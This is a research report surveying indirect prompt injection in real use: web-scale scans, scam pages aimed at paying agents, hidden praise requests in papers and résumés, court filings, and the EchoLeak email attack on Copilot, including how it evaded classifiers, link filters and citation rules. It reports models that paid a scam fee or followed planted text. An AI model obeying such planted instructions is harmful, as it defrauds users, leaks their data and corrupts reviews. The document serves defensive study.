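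| Format | Complied | Failed to finish | Complied, finished runs only | Complied, if failures had matched plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Failures explain part of the gap, but even the less favourable correction leaves plain text at least twice as risky as any other format. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the rest to clues that are lost in plain text. HTML code shows that a passage is a comment or is styled to be invisible, and a model can treat this as a warning sign. In plain text the passage looks like any other sentence, as it did in Saxton's test.

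Conversion to plain text normally removes headers and comments, so some of the plain-text runs may have contained no instruction to obey. If so, 3.9% understates how often models comply with an instruction that reaches them. Of the four formats, only the raw response includes headers, and models hardly ever obeyed instructions in it.

Results also varied with model size, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

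| Models | Runs | Complied | Failed to finish | Pointed out the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| 5 medium (8 to 70 billion) | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| 3 large (70 billion or more) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| 2 closed (size not public) | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

Small models produced 50 of the 81 successes. The other three groups together produced 31, too few to support the apparent result that large models are weaker than medium ones. In six runs, the model identified the instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German while warning the user about the page.

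In the trial, instructions now on the web occasionally distorted a summary. The trial is less informative about the strongest assistants, because only two of the models were closed, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. The researchers also did not test whether an obeyed instruction would go on to affect an agent's actions. Each wording has equal weight in the sample, whether it was found once or thousands of times, so 3.9% is an average over different texts rather than over the pages an assistant might read.

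### Google's scan and the 32% rise

In April 2026 Google published a scan of several Common Crawl snapshots. Its researchers first searched for well-known injection phrases. They then used Gemini, Google's AI model, to classify each passage by its intent and by whether it was out of place in the document, and people reviewed the remaining passages. A model can catch distinctions that a list of phrases misses, although Khodayari and colleagues point out that a planted instruction might also fool the classifying model.

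Google found a similar mix. Some instructions were pranks, such as an invisible one to change the assistant's tone, and others were meant to keep AI agents away. Some businesses wanted assistants to promote them over competitors, and one of those instructions seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Other authors made the harmless request that AI summaries of their pages include relevant context. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and some told the assistant to delete the user's files. Google judged the malicious instructions to be unsophisticated and mostly the work of individuals running experiments or playing pranks. It saw little use of the stronger data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

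Google reports a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no underlying count, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Data from Khodayari and colleagues suggest that it started from a low number. Their nearest equivalents, data theft and destructive commands, come to 170 instances on no more than 34 hosts. At that scale, one operator could produce a 32% rise by adding a line to every page of a site. Google also does not state whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots, which it says vary between two and three billion pages. The rise is a reason to repeat the scan, but it is weak evidence of a trend.

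### A second count of header instructions

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) describes a scan of HTTP headers alone by the security firm Signals Corps. The scan covered 217,097,223 responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. Andrews looked for headers written for AI systems and found them on 7,959 sites. On 7,271 of these, the header was a pointer, which tells an agent where to find another resource. Only 30 sites sent what Andrews counts as an injection attempt, and 22 of those were pranks.

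Khodayari and colleagues report 7,887 header injections on 1,640 hosts, which seems impossible to reconcile with 30 sites. Three differences account for most of the gap:

- **What counts.** Andrews sorts headers by what they do and reserves "injection" for those that try to give an agent orders. Khodayari's team counted every header that contained one of its phrases, without review. They found 59 matches in headers named X-AI-License, for example, and counted all of them.
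- **The unit.** Andrews counts a site once, however many of its pages send the header. The 7,887 are separate instances.
- **Where they looked.** Most of the 1,640 hosts came from Censys and Shodan. In Common Crawl, site operators' instructions of every kind, including those in headers, were on only 179 hosts.

Within Common Crawl, the two scans found similar rates. One found 30 sites in 217 million responses, or about 140 per billion, and the other found 179 hosts in 1.2 billion URLs, or about 150 per billion. The comparison is rough because the number of sites does not grow in proportion to the number of pages, and the 179 hosts include some without header instructions. But it suggests that the two teams found similar things on the web and described them differently.

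Andrews also reports another 1,709 sites with headers that matched the firm's AI keywords but weren't meant for AI. A detector that checked only header names would have wrongly flagged 910 of them.

A header matters only if the assistant's software passes it to the model. In the firm's October 2026 tests, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this during everyday tasks such as checking whether a site was up. Three Claude models found the test instructions and did not act on them by default. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they followed the instructions in seven of nine runs. Nine runs is a small test, but the result makes sense because the user had in effect given the site authority to issue instructions.

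Two newer scans looked at llms.txt, a file in which a website can offer language models a short guide to its contents. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 of these files. A plugin had generated two thirds of them, and a few contained prompt injections. In October 2026 Andrews's firm checked the llms.txt responses of 113,457 sites and found injection attempts on two of them. An author who plants text in an llms.txt file may have few readers. Common Crawl cites a study of 137,210 domains by the marketing-software company Ahrefs, in which 97% of the llms.txt files received no requests.

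### What the scans miss

Common Crawl omits much of what assistants read. According to Google, Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. People have already seen prompt injections on social media, and Google announced a separate study of them. Common Crawl also lacks private email and documents, so none of these scans can count instructions from email senders. The scans probably undercount defensive prompts too, because site owners who object to AI are more likely than most to block crawlers, which keeps their sites out of the archive.

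Khodayari and colleagues also acknowledge that they would miss instructions that a site shows only to particular AI agents. Some sites already check whether a visitor is an AI bot, which could let them show it different text. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded the result of such a check, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as an AI bot. The archive might therefore include text meant for AI bots in general, but probably not text meant for one company's assistant.

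Even within the text that is available, the number of matches depends heavily on the choice of search phrases. One individual's project, *Indirect prompt injection · measurement instrument*, searched posts by AI agents' accounts. Of these, 1.48% matched at least one keyword, but only 0.083% matched a high-confidence phrase, an 18-fold difference. An earlier version of the scanner flagged harmless words such as "redundant" because they contained a keyword.

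Missed instructions are harder to measure than false matches. Khodayari and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because their method can miss instructions that are disguised, in other languages, in images or worded in a new way. Skilled authors have good reason to avoid stock phrases, which models and filters recognise most easily. Scans may therefore find mostly crude instructions partly because they search for crude ones. No list of phrases would catch text like Zhang and colleagues' false refund claim, which contains no instruction.

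## Reports of live attacks planted on websites

Scans count planted instructions but give little detail about any one page, while security companies have described some pages more closely. In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, described 12 cases. In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for Forcepoint, described ten. In the middle of the year, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns. The reports show that some people are trying to take money through other people's assistants, but none identifies anyone who lost money or data because an assistant followed instructions on a web page.

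### A fake software library with a $3 fee for agents

The first campaign Zscaler describes uses a website for a fake Python library (ready-made code for programmers to build on) called requests-secure-v2. The scammer filled the page's code with search terms about installing the library and fixing errors, so that the site would rank high when a developer's agent looked for help. Few other pages compete for an invented name, so ranking high is probably easier than giving an agent a reason to search for it. A project with the same name on the code-sharing site GitHub links to the website and may be meant to provide that reason.

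An agent that opens the page reads that the library will keep failing until the developer buys a $3 licence key. The scammer hid this claim from visitors in text positioned off the screen and in the page's structured data, which presents the key as an ordinary product with a link to a Stripe checkout page. The page also has code that takes a payment of about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and then displays a made-up key. The agent can fall for the scam without abandoning its task, because the payment looks like one more step in fixing the user's error.

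To pay, an agent would need access to a card or cryptocurrency wallet and permission to spend without asking. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in an isolated test environment with no real money. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, suggested in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that the scammer may have kept the price low to avoid triggering fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. This is plausible, but Zscaler's test can't confirm it because the agent had no spending limit.

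Nobody has shown that a real agent paid. The scammer's wallet had received money, but only in amounts larger than the one requested on the page, and Zscaler suspects that these came from earlier attacks. Cryptocurrency transfers are public, so the lack of payments in the requested amount is fair evidence that few or no agents paid that way. Only Stripe and the account holder can see card payments. The site also shows the same payment options to human developers, so even a payment of the right size would not prove that an agent made it.

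The second campaign needs no payment tool. Its author copied the website of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at debank.auction and added hidden text instructing models to rank the site first for searches such as "DeBank Login", avoid the word "auction" and trust an invented user score of 9.9 out of 10. If an assistant complied, its user might visit the fake site, believing it to be real.

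Zscaler asked the same 26 models which DeBank pages they trusted. None accepted the fake page when the real site was included. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the other pages did not include the official one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other page. The attack therefore works best when the assistant has nothing to compare the page with, which is more likely for an obscure company.

### A scam advertisement with 24 messages for its reviewer

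Unit 42's main case is a page that sells "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its author also planted instructions telling any AI system that checks advertisements to approve the page. In some of these instructions, the author claims that a compliance team has already validated the content.

This author does not need a search engine to bring an assistant to the page, because an advertising platform that checks where its adverts lead will fetch it. The assistant does not need unusual access either, because a reviewer already has the power to approve adverts. Retrieval and access usually limit content authors, but here the outcome depends on whether the model complies.

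Unit 42 found 24 attempts on the page, while about three quarters of the pages in its data had only one. The author made text transparent, shrank it to nothing, put it in code attributes and repeated it in several languages. A script decoded another copy after a delay, so that a scanner that checked only the initial page would miss it. One version imitated the end of a data record and added a field that set the result to "approved".

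Some hidden text may be lost before it reaches the model, as in Saxton's test, so including twenty-four copies makes it likely that at least one gets through. Repetition helps less against a model that recognises the request, because a model that refuses the first copy will probably refuse the rest.

Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an advertisement checker in real use. Sales of the glasses would not prove that the attack worked, because a scam advert can get past a reviewer for other reasons.

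Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports similar attempts against the company itself. In March 2026 Cloudflare, which runs other people's websites and code on its servers, found customers' scripts containing instructions meant to manipulate its AI detection systems.

### Which of the other attempts were serious?

The two most alarming items in Forcepoint's list are an instruction to make a payment and an instruction to delete data. On perceptivepumpkin.com, a comment in the page's code gives a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps for sending it. To follow it, an agent would need a browser logged in to PayPal and permission to send any sum. Sewani infers from the exact amount and steps that the author meant the instruction for immediate use. But a joke could just as easily include those details, and a smaller sum would be less likely to attract notice.

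The deletion attempt is a command, in plain view on a Brazilian-looking site, that removes a directory and everything in it.

A coding agent would need command-line access with administrator rights to run the command. Sewani reads the directory's name, agy/BU, as a reference to backups. If the command targets only that directory, it would do nothing on the many machines without it. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google judged that a similar but broader command, meant to delete all of a user's files, was unlikely to succeed.

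Several of the other payloads have a milder explanation than the one Forcepoint gives. The last column below is inference from the payloads' wording, since nobody seems to have asked the people who wrote them.

| What the text asks for | Forcepoint's reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| A secret API key, and silence about "the flag" | Theft of credentials | A security puzzle, in which players search for a hidden "flag" |
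| A refusal on copyright grounds, then a poem about corn | Denial of service | A site owner who objects to AI summaries |
| Credit for a named consultant, and the word "cows" | Unauthorised promotion | A blogger advertising himself and having fun |
| A visit to the page /admin.php | Access to an administrator's page | Bait that reveals automated visitors |
| A refusal, in a comment labelled "AI funnies" | Denial of service, with the label as cover | A joke |

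Forcepoint and Unit 42 each found a site whose metadata directs AI agents to donate through a Stripe page. These requests are harder to dismiss because, even if the site owners sincerely want donations, they are asking an agent to spend its user's money.

### Attempts that turned into losses in the retelling

Zscaler writes that its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", although they took place in a sandbox. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns caused financial losses and classes the harm as realised. Zscaler's report documents no such loss. On a later product page, Forcepoint describes its ten payloads as "working attacks", but Sewani's report gives no instance of one working.

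A confirmed theft from May 2026 provides a contrast. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had a cryptocurrency wallet through a service called Bankr. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker gave the wallet a digital token that unlocked its transfer tools, then posted a coded reply. Grok translated the code into plain text, and Bankr's bot treated the translation as a valid command (Giskard, 2026). The bot sent away tokens worth $150,000 to $174,000, and the attacker later returned about 80% of them.

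The attacker wrote to Grok on X instead of planting a web page, which makes them closer to a user of Grok than to a content author. The theft shows how much an agent that controls a wallet can lose when it trusts text from another AI system, but it is not evidence that the website campaigns have succeeded.

### Limits of what security firms can see

All three firms sell products that they say protect against these attacks, and each report names its firm's products. This gives the firms a reason to choose striking examples and to interpret them as crimes. It does not make the cases false, and anyone can check the published addresses while the pages are still online.

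Unit 42's severity scale adds to this effect. The firm rates each case by what would happen if the attack worked, because it has little information about which attacks work. One of its "critical" cases is a copyright notice, visible at the bottom of a personal website, that also asks for a company's contact details.

Unit 42 reports that 14.2% of the intents in its data were data destruction, while Khodayari and colleagues found destructive commands in about 1% of their collection. Unit 42's percentages also call for caution because the firm does not give the number of cases behind them. The three shares it publishes for intent (28.6%, 14.2% and 9.5%) almost exactly match 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21, so the sample may be small, although a larger one could give the same result.

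The reports also overlap. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the $5,000 PayPal site, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a site selling running shoes. The firms therefore agree partly because they found the same pages.

The lack of reported victims is weak evidence that there are none, because a successful attack that nobody noticed would look the same in these reports as a failed one. Like the scans, the reports seldom show which agents read a page. The user may never connect a $3 charge with a web page, and a company whose agent made the payment has little reason to announce it.

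### Tools for sale and what an attack costs

Criminals have started to sell software for this attack. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes tools, offered on closed forums, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing planted instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported these findings to a wider audience in August but did not independently confirm them.

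The calendar tool hides its instruction in what looks like a meeting agenda. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an assistant summarising the day's meetings may read an invitation before the user has accepted it. In Proofpoint's example, the instruction is to upload data to the attacker and then delete the evidence. Sellers also plan to put instructions in adverts, which would let them reach readers of websites they do not control.

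Some of the products may not work. One tool puts its instruction in a part of the PDF file that an assistant might never process. The advertisements show that sellers expect buyers, but not that anyone has used the tools to steal. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and says that most reports of prompt injection still come from researchers. It suspects that criminals have seen little need to change because deceiving people still works so well.

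At $3 per payment, a scammer who rented a tool for $150 a month would need 50 payments a month to cover the rent, before Stripe's fees. If visiting agents were spread evenly over Zscaler's 26 models and behaved as they did in the test, that would take about 325 visits a month from agents allowed to spend money. This may be a lot for an obscure site today. But SC Media reported that the page's heavily commented code looks AI-generated, so the scammer may have paid much less than $150. The site can also earn money from human visitors, in which case the instructions for agents are a cheap addition to an ordinary scam.

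Most of these attacks take little skill. In Unit 42's data, 85.2% of the methods for overcoming a model's safeguards were social engineering, such as claiming to be an administrator or presenting the request as a compliance check. Even the glasses page, which used far more methods than most, had labels in its code, such as "Layer 1", that would help an investigator find the methods.

### Following the money to an author

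The firms have traced some attacks to accounts, but not to named criminals. Zscaler linked ten sites to one GitHub account, Open-Agent-Utilities. The sites' pretexts include visa applications, restaurant bookings and copyright disputes. One of the ten is the running-shoe site, where the operator uses hidden text to pressure an agent to buy a $45 pair immediately. Unit 42 had listed that site in March, so the operator seems to have been active for at least four months.

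The operator might be a researcher running an experiment, since the shoe page describes the purchase as part of a test and the ten sites use different pretexts and small charges. Zscaler treats the operator as a criminal, and the false licence fee shown to human developers supports that view. Stripe could probably settle the question, because it has to know whom it pays. In the Grok case, most of the money came back only after holders of the stolen token worked out who the attacker was.

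## Hidden prompts in academic papers, job applications, court filings and coursework

The people behind the website scams tried to stay anonymous. Other content authors, such as researchers submitting papers, applicants sending résumés and parties to lawsuits filing motions, put their names on their documents because they want someone to judge them favourably. If the person judging a document gives it to an assistant, the author only has to change the assistant's assessment, as with the scam advertisement for glasses.

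### Requests for praise in academic papers

Journals and conferences normally ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. Many forbid reviewers to give the paper to a chatbot, but some reviewers do so anyway. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in 17 papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before formal review. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for the typical wording and found 18 such papers. In ten, the authors asked only for a positive review, in three for a recommendation to accept, and in two for both. In the other three, they dictated most of the review, including the strengths to praise and some minor, easily fixed weaknesses.

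The authors had used white or microscopic text. Outsiders could find it because arXiv lets anyone download a paper's source files and keeps every earlier version, as the computer scientist Nil Mamano explains in Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025). Conference submission systems are not public, so Lin's search would have missed papers whose authors removed the text before posting them. The 18 papers are therefore a minimum and give little indication of how common the practice is. Much of the wording was identical, which suggests copying. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* traces the idea to a November 2024 social media post by Jonathan Lorraine, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia.

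Lin found no hidden prompts in published journal papers in July 2025, but by November 2026 there was at least one. *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper after its five authors confirmed adding a prompt to a revised version. They had put it in the data availability statement, in white one-point type. It is unclear whether any of the paper's reviewers used AI.

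Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes another case. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, searched the PDF of a preprint for the word "ignore" and found a tiny text box, the same colour as the graph, inside a figure. The journal version doesn't have the box. Lin had expected authors to plant such text while papers were under review and remove it before publication.

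### Whether the hidden text changes a review

Experiments have had mixed results on whether these prompts work, partly because some models praise nearly everything. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), Collu and colleagues tested one of the hidden prompts found in arXiv papers. The model gave a very high rating with or without the prompt, and still listed weaknesses when told not to.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 12 models and 898 papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. They used a doctored font that shows people a harmless line about copyright, while software extracts a demand for a positive review. Among papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, a substantial fraction rose to 8 or above with it, though results varied sharply between model families. Even without the instruction, Llama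 3.3 70B rated papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 rated the ICLR papers about half a point lower. The null result in *Publish to Perish* may therefore have arisen because the model already gave high scores, rather than because it resisted the instruction.

The effect of a hidden prompt also depends on what the reviewer asks for. In a small test of Lin's, hidden prompts had no effect when the user had explicitly asked for criticism. Lin also cites a 98.6% success rate for hidden instructions, but this figure seems to come from a study that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe differently in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. By their account, the hidden instruction was to include a particular citation. A model that adds a harmless citation on request won't necessarily change its verdict on the paper.

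Wang and colleagues surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and found only limited evidence that manipulation has changed a real conference's or journal's decisions. A paper usually has several reviewers, and an editor or chair makes the decision, so one inflated review may not change the outcome.

Authors may not need hidden text to raise an AI reviewer's score. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that rewording only the abstract raised the average score by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer, and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The rewording took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper. It leaves no concealed passage for an editor to find and looks much like ordinary editing.

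### Conference organisers plant their own instructions

Conferences soon banned hidden requests for praise. In a 2025 statement that Willison reproduced, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, called them an attempt to subvert peer review but accepted hidden prompts that only detect whether a reviewer is using AI. ICLR and AISTATS classed requests for praise as misconduct for their 2026 meetings. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists new South Korean guidelines that ban hidden prompts.

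In 2026 the organisers of ICML used the detection method themselves, on every submitted paper. They describe it in Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. Some reviewers worked under a policy that allowed limited help from AI. Others had agreed to use none, and the organisers acted only against this group. The method had three steps:

- For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000.
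- They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, to include both phrases in any review.
- They searched the reviews for the paper's two phrases, and a person checked every match.

A list of that length gives about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer would almost never use the right pair by chance. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

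They found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. These papers belonged to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing in return for having their own work considered.

These 795 reviews are probably the best evidence so far that planted instructions work on assistants in everyday use, because the organisers, unlike the firms that reported website attacks, could read the output. But the organisers' instruction was easy to follow, because it was harmless and adding a phrase to a review fits the task of writing one. In their tests before the submission deadline, most models obeyed more than 80% of the time, compared with an average of 3.9% for real web instructions in plain text.

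The trap probably missed most of the reviewers who broke the rule. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents under the no-AI policy admitted using a language model (Dudík 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The organisers caught 506 reviewers, which would amount to 22.5% only if the policy had covered about 2,250 of ICML's more than 17,000 reviewers. The comparison is rough, because only 1,486 people answered the survey and some may have used a model without giving it the paper. Reviewers could also have removed the instruction, since the method was public for almost the entire review period.

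The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS hid instructions in its papers later in 2026, but its organisers declined to discuss the details. One reviewer, Sören Auer, saw the text after converting a PDF to a Word document. He recommended rejection because he assumed the paper's authors had planted it, then withdrew the recommendation when he found similar text in a second paper. The organisers have told reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalise the papers, but this doesn't help an author whose reviewer never mentions the prompt.

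### Job applications

Employers often use software to sort applications before a person reads them. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from 2019 to 2025 on the recruitment platform hireEZ. Their detector looks for text that is tiny, close to its background colour or otherwise almost invisible. A language model then judges whether someone hid the text to manipulate the screening.

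The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%, and manual checks suggest that 86% of its flags are correct. The researchers also inspected 100 résumés that had passed and found no hidden text. That sample is too small to rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of the résumés that passed, so the true rate could be several times higher than the measured one.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden keywords, mostly lists of skills, but no instruction. Some applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly used language models to screen résumés. Going by the published percentages, only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction to the model.

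Other sources suggest the practice is more common. In a survey by Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software, 41% of US job seekers admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters (Fortune, 2025). The survey counted people, some of whom may have tried it only once, whereas the hireEZ study counted résumés. That difference could explain part of the 40-fold gap but hardly all of it, and the résumé count deserves more weight.

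In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University article about the hireEZ study, Kingery (2026) says numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. But over that period, the share of résumés with hidden text fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% in the dataset with monthly figures. If the sevenfold rise refers to the estimated number of such résumés, the platform must have been receiving about ten times as many applications in November 2025 as in July 2024.

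There seems to be no good evidence on whether hidden text gets anyone hired. The hireEZ study had no data on hiring decisions, and its researchers chose not to test live systems because doing so might have harmed applicants. They suspect that keywords work better than instructions, because screening software often splits a résumé into fields such as skills and education and discards whatever doesn't fit.

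Recruiters told Rumage (2025) that hidden prompts don't work and can lose an applicant the job (*Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms*). In Expats.cz's *Job seekers in Czechia are hiding secret AI prompts in their CVs*, a recruiter explains that an average CV with a perfect AI rating attracts a closer look. Recruiters mainly know about the attempts they caught, so they may underestimate how often hidden prompts work. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* describes one failed attempt, in which a company's chief executive found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job.

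### Court filings

In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company in Connecticut without a lawyer, filed a motion containing white, three-point text. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the text instructed any AI model reading the motion to agree with the motion. Elliott wanted the court to reverse a clerk's refusal to grant him a default, which is a win granted when the other side fails to respond.

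Someone at the court noticed that one of Elliott's filings had more white space than his others and took a closer look. The court does not use AI to review documents, so the attempt could not have worked there. Elliott then hid jokes and a link to a cartoon clip in later filings. On 6 August Judge Walter Spader let the case continue but barred him from filing electronically. According to JetStream Security, Spader had found no earlier case of this kind in the United States. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that a Brazilian court had already fined two lawyers for using white text to tell the court's AI tools not to challenge their petition.

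Elliott says he was auditing the court. In his view, either no AI would read the text and nothing would happen, or an AI would read it and reveal that the court used one. But an assistant that obeyed the text would have produced an analysis in his favour, and nobody could have told that the hidden text was the cause. The audit could have succeeded only if the hidden text had been ignored and reported, or if it had tilted the case.

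404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott and, when the reporters asked about hidden text, said it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was a single test, and a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of what influenced it.

### Coursework

Teachers used hidden text before conference organisers did. Lin describes instructors who add an invisible instruction to an essay assignment, such as to mention Frankenstein and a banana. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot and submits the result without reading it, the instructor can tell from those references that the student used a chatbot.

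Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested how two assistants handle such a document. He made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. In one version, the PDF's extractable text also contained a sixth problem:

t² − 11t + 24 = 0

The same hidden layer had instructions for the assistant to identify itself, produce a cryptographic signature and repeat a phrase from the film *The Shining*. Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete answer sheet. Neither followed the odder hidden instructions, but both solved the sixth problem (t = 3 or t = 8).

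Both assistants also noted that the problem was not on the printed page. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content rather than instructions, and then gave the solution. Howard ran each condition once per assistant, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. It fits what happened at ICML, in that an assistant may reject a request that looks unrelated to its task and still accept one that looks like part of it.

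For a teacher, the sixth problem makes a better trap than a strange phrase. But both assistants mentioned the discrepancy, so among students who use an assistant, it would catch only those who don't read the answer sheet. It could also catch an honest blind student who relies on a screen reader. Screen readers can use a PDF's text layer, so that student might hear six problems and answer all of them.

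### Misconduct or self-defence?

Authors who hide requests for praise have a real grievance. One of them told Mamano that a reviewer had rejected an earlier paper in what looked like a purely AI-written review, although the other two leaned towards acceptance. The reviewer did not respond to follow-up questions, and the editors did not find a replacement. *My paper was probably reviewed by AI* (Hong, 2025) describes a similar rejection by a journal. The survey at ICML suggests such suspicions are often reasonable. Mamano's interviewee compares the hidden prompt to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, because it affects nobody who follows the rules.

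ICML's organisers reply that offering a reviewer a bribe is misconduct even though the reviewer must not accept it. Lin adds that a genuine trap would not benefit the person who sets it. An author could, for example, tell the model to review a different paper, but all 18 preprints had self-serving instructions. The hot sauce comparison fails for the same reason, since hot sauce exposes the thief but a glowing review gives nobody cause to ask how the reviewer wrote it. Mamano's interviewee said that in hindsight they would have chosen a neutral instruction, though an obvious one would also warn the reviewer.

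The comparison also assumes that the venue forbids AI. ICML allowed many reviewers to use it in limited ways, and AAAI, another AI conference, began giving every paper an official AI review starting with its 2026 meeting. A hidden request for praise would distort these authorised uses too. AI reviewing may also help authors more often than it hurts them. Wang and colleagues cite a study of ICLR 2024 in which papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one.

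On balance, the self-defence argument supports neutral detection prompts much better than requests for praise. The argument is weaker still for job applicants, since employers are usually free to screen with AI and applicants can list the skills they have in visible text. In court, Spader objected to the secrecy itself, because the other side cannot answer a hidden argument.

There is no settled view of how serious the offence is. An earlier version of Lin's abstract called the practice research misconduct. Lin now calls it a questionable research practice, a milder category, partly because the copied wording suggests that some authors followed a trend without much thought.

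Organisers' traps have critics too. Auer thinks presuming bad faith by setting a trap damages the trust that reviewing depends on. But Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews pasted from AI tools.

Authors who sign their documents take a much larger risk than anonymous scammers. A scammer whose text fails can try again on another site, but a researcher has perhaps three or four reviewers per paper and may lose the paper and some reputation if any of them notices the prompt. The risk also lasts, because arXiv keeps old versions and anyone can search them years later. Co-authors share the risk too. Mamano's interviewee had not told their co-authors about the prompt before the conference rejected the paper for scientific misconduct.

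The person named on a document did not necessarily plant the hidden text in it. One of the hireEZ researchers told Kingery that some applicants may have used a résumé template without knowing it contained hidden text.

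## Demonstrations against deployed assistants through email, documents, comments and code

A hidden request for praise can only change an assistant's judgement, but a content author can do much more when the assistant can open email, search files or run commands. Security researchers have tested such attacks on commercial products, mostly in their own accounts or copies, and usually told the vendor before publishing. A successful demonstration proves that an attack was possible on the version tested, but measuring how often such attacks succeed takes controlled trials. The vendor may also have fixed the flaw by the time people read about it.

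### An email that Copilot retrieves along with company files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

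The sender needed an employee's email address but did not need to know what the employee would ask Copilot, because the email McHugh describes had many topic headings and a question about almost any office matter might retrieve it. The researchers had considered a subtler method, altering a few characters in each copy of the instructions to spread out the copies' embeddings. They could not tune it because they did not know which embedding model Copilot used, and the headings were enough.

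The employee then asked Copilot an ordinary work question. If Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents, the planted instruction led the model to put the most sensitive item it could find into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, so the full address, including the data in it, was sent to the image's server without the employee clicking on anything.

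To get that far, the email had to pass four safeguards:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions. The researchers worded theirs as a request to the employee and never mentioned AI.
- A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites. One of these was a Teams service that would fetch any outside address on request.
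- Copilot normally names the sources of an answer. The email told its reader not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons.

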